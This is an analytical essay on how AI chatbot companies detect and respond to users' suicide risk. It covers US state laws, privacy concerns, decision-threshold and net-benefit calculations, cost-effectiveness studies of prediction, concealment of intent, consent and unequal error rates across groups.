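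OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. A month later, it introduced parental alerts and was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate some of these responses, but most of their rules cover only what a user expresses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing it from producing suicidal content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service if a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The law does not explicitly require detection, although an operator can hardly make the referral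 without noticing the expression.

From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report with the number of crisis referrals and their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The same section requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. However, the number of referrals doesn't measure misses or false alarms. A company's count could double because it caught twice as many people at risk or because it showed the banner to more people who weren't, such as novelists. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

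New York's law is more explicit about detection. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol with reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm "expressed by a user". Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law defines neither an "expression" of self-harm nor what efforts are reasonable. The requirement might therefore cover an indirect hint, but it would not cover a user who gives no sign of suicidal thoughts. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

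By mid-2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, all of which require a protocol for responding when users express suicidal ideation or self-harm, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect in January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Oregon's law requires detection of suicidal ideation, among other things (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and Washington's protocols must also identify eating disorders (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*).

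| Law | Starts | What it requires on suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect what users express, and a crisis referral |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | A protocol, with a crisis referral when users express suicidal ideation |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | January 2027 | Detection of suicidal ideation, and a crisis referral |
| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | A protocol that identifies suicidal ideation |
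| California's SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Further action if the operator determines that a child is in imminent danger |

California's governor signed the last of these, Adam's Law, in September 2026. It is named after the 16-year-old in Raine v. OpenAI, and OpenAI supported it. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" must do at least one of two things. It can notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the notice would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can connect the child directly to a crisis line. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stricter law, reporting that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

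An earlier version of the law would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final version leaves more room for judgement, which should reduce harmful alerts to parents. But the duty begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat exists, so an operator that looks less carefully may have to act less often. Annual reports cannot show this, but the risk assessments and independent audits that the law also requires might. Industry groups objected to the bill's cost and its overlap with SB 243, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

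None of these duties requires a company to find people who successfully hide their intent, so a company can comply fully while missing most people who conceal it. Leaving this out is probably sensible, since a legal duty to find them would push companies towards very low alert thresholds and many false alarms.

### The privacy objection

Every response that depends on a flag requires a company to analyse conversations that users may consider private. *Independent Clinical Evaluation* reports that people who turn to language models for mental health support often cite privacy and freedom from stigma as reasons, but it calls that privacy an illusion. A company has to screen everyone to find a few people at risk, and some users might not have confided in the chatbot if they had understood this.

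OpenAI responds that it limits what it shares and with whom. Adults have to opt in to Trusted Contact, and the contact never sees the chat. Parents have no access to their teenager's conversations by default, and OpenAI promises in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that even in an emergency it will share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager.

These limits protect users from having their conversations shared. They do less to restrict the company's own access, because the automated screening happens before the user gets any warning. Leaving out the transcript may also do little to reassure someone who has told only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, since the notice reveals the fact they were hiding. OpenAI may also share information related to trusted contacts with the authorities when the law requires it or when the company considers it necessary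 for safety.

Laws can require companies to keep more records. Under SB 1119, a chatbot's long-term memory is off by default for children, except for information needed to keep them safe. If an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must keep for at least three years any of the child's conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm. These records could help a family or a court find out what went wrong, but they also preserve what a child wrote in a crisis for years afterward.

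## What accuracy would justify intervention

The accuracy a company needs before it intervenes depends on how much the response helps people at risk and how much it harms everyone else it reaches. No single accuracy figure can justify intervention in general, because a helpline link and a police visit affect someone flagged by mistake very differently.

### The threshold probability

Suppose that a flagged user has probability p of being a true case. Acting brings a benefit B if the user is a true case and has a cost C if not. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so acting does more good than harm when p × B > (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the threshold probability:

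act if p > C / (B + C)

If one correct action does as much good as nine mistaken ones do harm, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a mistaken action does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for medical treatment and notes that the ratio of harm to benefit is typically subjective, so it varies among clinicians and patients.

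*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B, for a person who has the condition, as the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it. If a response makes no difference to people at risk, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so even a perfect detector could not justify that response.

Prediction needs a slightly different formula because the response harms everyone who receives it, including those who would have attempted suicide, but prevents only some attempts. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore divide the harm of treatment by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. It is worth taking only if the risk of a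 heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%, so a more effective treatment can be justified by a less accurate prediction.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended this reasoning to when a doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment. A test is useful at middling probabilities, where its result could change the decision. For a chatbot, the test is a question about suicidal thoughts. In the earlier example of 100 worrying conversations, a denial lowered the probability of such thoughts from 30% to 18%. That is enough to rule out a response with a threshold of 25%, but the company should go ahead with one whose threshold is 5% whatever the user answers. It would make sense for a chatbot to stop offering a crisis line after a denial only if the probability were then close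 to zero, and in this example it is still 18%.

### Net benefit

The threshold shows when to act on one person. To judge a whole detector, Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = correct flags / N − w × false alarms / N

N is the number of people screened, and w is the odds at the threshold probability, which equal C / B. Vickers and colleagues compare the calculation to an importer's profit, with w as the exchange rate between false alarms and correct flags. A net benefit of 0.005 means the detector is worth as much as one that finds 5 true cases per 1,000 people screened and raises no false alarms.

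The table uses the earlier invented detector with the strict threshold. Among a million users, 10,000 of whom were having suicidal thoughts, it flagged 5,250 correctly and 9,900 incorrectly, for a PPV of 35%. The values in the second column are also invented, and the net benefits are per million users.

| Response | One correct use is worth | Threshold | Net benefit if only flagged users receive it | Net benefit if everyone receives it |
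|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline link | 500 unneeded links | 0.2% | 5,230 | 8,020 |
| Notice to a chosen contact | 3 mistaken notices | 25% | 1,950 | −320,000 |
| Police visit | A third of a mistaken visit | 75% | −24,450 | −2,960,000 |

The same detector is good enough for showing the link and the notice, but it does far more harm than good if it is used to send police. Net benefit is positive when PPV exceeds the threshold probability, so the detector's PPV of 35% is high enough for a 25% threshold but not for the 75% threshold for police visits. To meet that threshold with the same 5,250 correct flags, the detector could raise at most 1,750 false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 99.8%. The real requirement is stricter, because the example counts anyone with suicidal thoughts as a true case, while a police visit makes sense only for someone in immediate danger. Net benefit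 can't be compared across rows, because each row uses the benefit of its own response as the unit.

Showing everyone the helpline link is better than using the detector, as long as one useful link is worth more than about 206 unneeded ones. A company can also set different thresholds for different responses. The lower threshold in the same example found 6,750 people but raised 49,500 false alarms. It would increase the net benefit of the link from 5,230 to about 6,650 but reduce that of the notice from 1,950 to −9,750.

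*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* shows the same pattern in real data, using a model that predicts self-harm or suicide within 30 days among people prescribed medication for opioid dependence. For thresholds up to 0.06%, screening everyone was about as good as using the model. Above that, the model was better, and at a threshold of 0.15% it identified 69% of those who went on to harm themselves. At 10%, its net benefit was close to zero. The model could help decide who gets an inexpensive check, but it would add almost nothing to a decision that requires a risk of 10% or more.

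This is why some researchers object when critics dismiss prediction models for their low positive predictive value. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues that net benefit should decide whether to use a model, but accepts that an intervention may turn out not to be worthwhile for any patient. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* adds that the threshold can differ between patients, since a clinician might reasonably require a higher risk before admitting someone with good support at home. A chatbot company usually knows little about a user's support at home.

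The formula also needs real probabilities, which a model can get badly wrong even if it ranks people correctly by risk. Many safety classifiers produce scores that are not designed to be probabilities. A self-harm score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of users with that score are at risk, so a company has to check what share of them are.

A company also can't simply write the threshold into a model's instructions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested whether language models pass a decision to a human when their chance of being wrong is high enough to justify it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, chose correctly 62% of the time. Telling it how bad an error was relative to an escalation raised this to only 64%, and letting it reason without that information had no effect, but doing both raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini reached 87% with both. The tasks were not about suicide, and larger models may do better,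 but a company should test whether its model applies the threshold.

### How accurate prediction must be in primary care

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues made the most detailed calculation of this kind for suicide in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021). They simulated American adults who have a primary care doctor to estimate how accurately a health system would have to predict suicide attempts for prevention to be worth the money.

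In the simulated population, the 1% of people at highest risk had a 15% chance of attempting suicide within a year, compared with less than 0.01% for the 90% at lowest risk. About 9% of attempts were fatal. Each patient predicted to be at high risk had a short extra appointment, which cost the health system $76, and was then offered one of two interventions. Follow-up contact consisted of a safety plan and about four phone calls. It cost $96 and reduced suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment, involved about 12 sessions, cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%. These effects came from meta-analyses of trials, and Ross and colleagues assumed that they lasted a year.

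They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. They counted an intervention as cost-effective if it cost the health system at most $150,000 per QALY gained.

| | Follow-up contact | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity (95% confidence interval) | 17% (7% to 37%) | 36% (23% to 60%) |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
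| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Sensitivity needed if treatment works half as well | 34% | 74% |
| Sensitivity needed if the population's risk is half as high | 34% | 72% |
| Sensitivity needed if half of patients accept | 25% | 39% |

CBT works better than follow-up calls but requires a more accurate prediction. With a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 25%, CBT prevented three times as many attempts as the calls but added six times as much to health care costs. That accuracy was enough to justify the calls, at $107,000 per QALY, but not CBT, at $221,000. The calls would have lowered the suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

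The required PPVs are very low. At a PPV of 0.8%, 124 of every 125 flagged patients would not attempt suicide within the year, and the health system would have to offer follow-up contact to roughly 750 people to prevent one attempt. Ross and colleagues defend these low values by comparing them with thresholds for other preventive treatment. American guidelines recommend blood thinners for people with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

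By this standard, the three existing models that Ross and colleagues compared were all accurate enough for follow-up contact, with sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at 95% specificity. But if a health system would spend only $50,000 per QALY, follow-up contact would have required a sensitivity of 57%, which none of them reached. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* (Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues, 2022) modelled a different tool in English mental health services. With a 1% risk threshold, the tool saved money and slightly improved health in the model. Fazel, who helped develop the tool, co-wrote the study.

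Ross and colleagues recommended pilot projects but called large-scale use premature. Most of the evidence for the interventions came from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Nobody knew whether the interventions would work for outpatients whom a health system had contacted first. A large trial was under way.

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care alone or with one of two extra programmes, which staff delivered mainly through online messages. Over 18 months, patients offered care management, an outreach programme, harmed themselves about as often as those in usual care (hazard ratio 1.07, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.37). Patients offered online training in coping skills harmed themselves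 more often than those in usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64).

The trial did not exactly test what Ross and colleagues modelled, because online messages may work less well than phone calls and only 31% of patients offered care management actively took part. But if an intervention has no effect, no prediction is accurate enough to justify it. Gregory Simon, who led the trial, and colleagues blamed these low-intensity programmes and wrote that the results do not argue against identifying people at risk, according to Psychiatric News (2022). Their explanation is reasonable, but a chatbot company's messages to its users would probably resemble the online programmes more than phone calls from a clinic.

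### Why the figures do not carry over to a chatbot

A clinic knows who its patients are and can phone them or ask them to come in, whereas a chatbot company may have only an email address. Even if the company can identify a user, it can't arrange the $76 appointment, and the user may live somewhere with no affordable therapist.

Ross and colleagues also assumed that 99% of patients would accept follow-up contact, a figure from a trial with military personnel who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. If only 31% accepted, as in the outpatient trial, the PPV needed for attempts would roughly double, to about 1.6%. Strangers contacted by a technology company might accept even less often.

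Ross and colleagues simulated assessing each person once a year, but a chatbot can flag people every week. If the hypothetical company with 1.2 million weekly flags paid for an appointment after each one, it would spend about $91 million a week. Its users' risk may also differ from that of American primary care patients, but this matters less for the required PPV, which barely changed when the simulated population's risk was halved or doubled. A company could therefore treat a PPV of about 1% for attempts as a rough starting point for offering follow-up calls, if it could provide them.

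The simulation included only financial costs. Ross and colleagues had no primary care data on other harms, such as stigma, and left them out, which is defensible for an optional phone call. A police visit causes greater harms that do not appear in any health budget. Ross and colleagues also assumed that the response did not affect the accuracy of later predictions. This is plausible for a model that uses old medical records, but chatbot users can change what they type after an intervention.

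### When users conceal intent

Concealment can reduce the benefit of acting. In the table of responses, one correct notice to a contact did as much good as three mistaken ones did harm, so notifying was justified if at least 25% of flags were correct. If people who hide suicidal thoughts are half as likely to accept the contact's help, a correct notice offsets only 1.5 mistaken ones, and the required accuracy rises to 40%. Flags based on these people's weaker signs are also less likely to be that accurate. In the invented example, only 3.6% of the extra flags produced by lowering the detector's threshold were correct.

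However, someone who has told nobody has more to gain from a successful response than someone who has told a therapist and may already be getting help. Which effect is larger probably depends on the type of response, since a person who rejects a visit from a relative might still use an anonymous crisis line.

A costly response can also make people who had been open start hiding their thoughts. Net benefit then needs another term:

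net benefit = correct flags / N − w × false alarms / N − v × disclosures lost / N

The last term counts people who would have disclosed suicidal thoughts but stay silent because of the response. Each loses what an open conversation would have offered, such as a supportive reply or a direct question about safety, and v is the size of that loss relative to the benefit of one correct response. The correct flags are those that remain after users have reacted.

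In the invented example, sending notices had a net benefit of 1,950 per million users. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 open users stop disclosing. The detector catches 95% of open cases but only 10% of hidden ones, so correct flags fall from 5,250 to 3,975. The false alarms still subtract 3,300. If each lost disclosure does as much harm as one correct notice does good (v = 1), the net benefit is 3,975 − 3,300 − 1,500, or −825, and the company should not send notices.

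With v = 1, a strong response does more harm than good once about 21% of open users stop disclosing. That threshold is 46% if a lost disclosure does no harm beyond the missed notice, and 14% if the additional harm is twice the benefit of a correct notice. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, more than half of the participants with suicidal thoughts hid or understated them at least once, though the prospect of a call probably did not cause all of this concealment. A loss of 21% is therefore plausible enough that a company should measure it before concluding that a strong response helps.

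The value of an open conversation is disputed. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems and found that they most often turned to chatbots because they thought disclosure would have bad consequences for them, not because care was out of reach. If telling a chatbot starts to have the same consequences, these users may have nowhere else they are willing to talk. But participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year also reported more responses that facilitated harm and more reliance on the chatbot. The mother of the woman whose death NPR reported believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If an open conversation with a chatbot replaces human help, the user loses less when it ends, and telling a contact may help more.

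Duty-to-warn laws for therapists provide some evidence that breaching confidentiality can backfire. After the California court ruling in Tarasoff, many American states required or allowed therapists to warn people whom a patient had threatened. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that mandatory warnings increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment that would have prevented violence. An earlier analysis, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013), associated the laws with about 9% more teenage suicides but no increase among adults.

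These are statistical comparisons of states by a single author, and other differences between states could explain part of the results. The laws also concern threats to others, so the link with suicide is indirect. The finding on teenagers still matters because alerting parents is among the stronger responses that chatbots already use.

### Three positions on false alarms

The threshold formula supports acting only on high confidence when the response is coercive. People who favor this rule can argue that nobody should face a police visit or lose their privacy because of a weak statistical signal. But applying the rule to every response would deny a helpline link to people who would benefit from it, and would exclude nearly everyone who conceals intent. Requiring high confidence in a prediction of death would mean never acting. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* cites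 research in which up to 99.8% of patients whom clinicians considered high risk did not die by suicide in the near future.

Others would help everyone instead of trying to predict who is at risk. In *Pokorny's complaint* (2017), Nielssen, Wallace and Large start from a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They write that later studies have found much the same. They want mental health services to define an adequate standard of care and try to give it to all patients, much as hospitals take the same infection precautions with everyone.

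For a chatbot, this could mean relying on responses that need no flag, such as easily found crisis lines, which also reach people who conceal intent. When a response takes few resources and carries little risk, giving it to everyone can have a higher net benefit than using a detector, as with the helpline link in the table. But scarce or intrusive responses still require a way to choose who gets them. Even seemingly mild help can do harm, as with the online skills training, where patients who received it harmed themselves more often.

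A third view is that a company should accept many false alarms because death is irreversible. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes a model judge for mental health conversations, compares a crisis flag to a smoke alarm. It argues that a false positive only "costs a human a second look", while a false negative means losing what the screen exists to protect. But the number of second looks depends on the model, as three judges flagged between 10.7% and 16.2% of the same 3,000 items.

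Death is irreversible, which is a good reason to make B very large, but the threshold also depends on how often a response prevents a death and how often it causes harm. In the earlier calculation for deaths within a week, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity raised about 7,300 false alarms for each correct flag. If a company sent the police after every flag, and each correctly targeted visit had a 50% chance of preventing the death, there would be about 14,600 mistaken visits for each life saved. If more than one in 14,600 of those mistaken visits led to a death, through violence, a harmful hospital admission or a later decision not to seek help, the policy would cause more deaths than it prevented.

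The smoke alarm argument is stronger when the response is only a second look. At five minutes each, reading 7,300 conversations takes about 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one person's work. Even if only half of the correct flags led to a life saved, 30 weeks of work per life would be reasonable. But this assumes that the reviewer can tell which of the 7,300 users is about to die. If the conversation doesn't reveal it, the reviewer will either dismiss the true case or pass many false alarms on to a stronger response. Recognising current suicidal thoughts is more realistic than predicting a death. The strict detector in the invented example raised only about two false alarms for each correct flag, so a second look at every flag is easy to justify.

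### Consent and who bears the errors

The harms and benefits in these calculations are mostly other people's estimates of what a user would want. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's own values by multiplying the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it. Similarly, a user who would be very upset by a mistaken notice needs a higher threshold than one who would hardly mind. A company could let users choose whether a contact is told after any worrying sign or only after a plain statement of intent.

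Consent works best in advance. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency. Agreeing beforehand reduces the harm of a false alarm, because the user has accepted that mistakes will happen, and it may also mean that fewer users stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. That still leaves the question of what to do about someone who never agreed. Some would override a refusal because suicidal crises often pass and the person may later be glad of the help. This argument is strong when someone is clearly in immediate danger, but weak for most flags, because many of the people refusing are not suicidal.

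The company that chooses the threshold bears few of the consequences of its mistakes. A missed case may lead to a lawsuit, but a mistaken notice burdens the user and the contact, and a mistaken police visit burdens the user and the public. A company that considers only its own interests may therefore send too many alerts that cost it nothing and pay for too little human review.

Error rates can also differ between groups of users. Yates Coley and colleagues studied two models that predicted suicide after outpatient mental health visits (reported in Psychiatric News, 2021). According to MDedge, one model identified 41% of the visits followed by suicide among White patients, but only 7% among American Indian and Alaskan Native patients and 3% among Black patients. Coley and colleagues suggest that models based on health records may be less accurate for people who have had less access to care.

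An average can hide such a gap. Suppose a chatbot's detector had a sensitivity of 41% for most users and 3% for one group, with a base rate of 1% and a specificity of 99% in both. If the benefit of one correct notice to a contact equals the harm of three mistaken ones, the net benefit per 100,000 users would be 80 for the majority and −300 for the group. If the group were a tenth of all users, the overall figure would still be positive, at 42. People in the group would be as likely as anyone else to suffer a false alarm, but far less likely to get help when they needed it.
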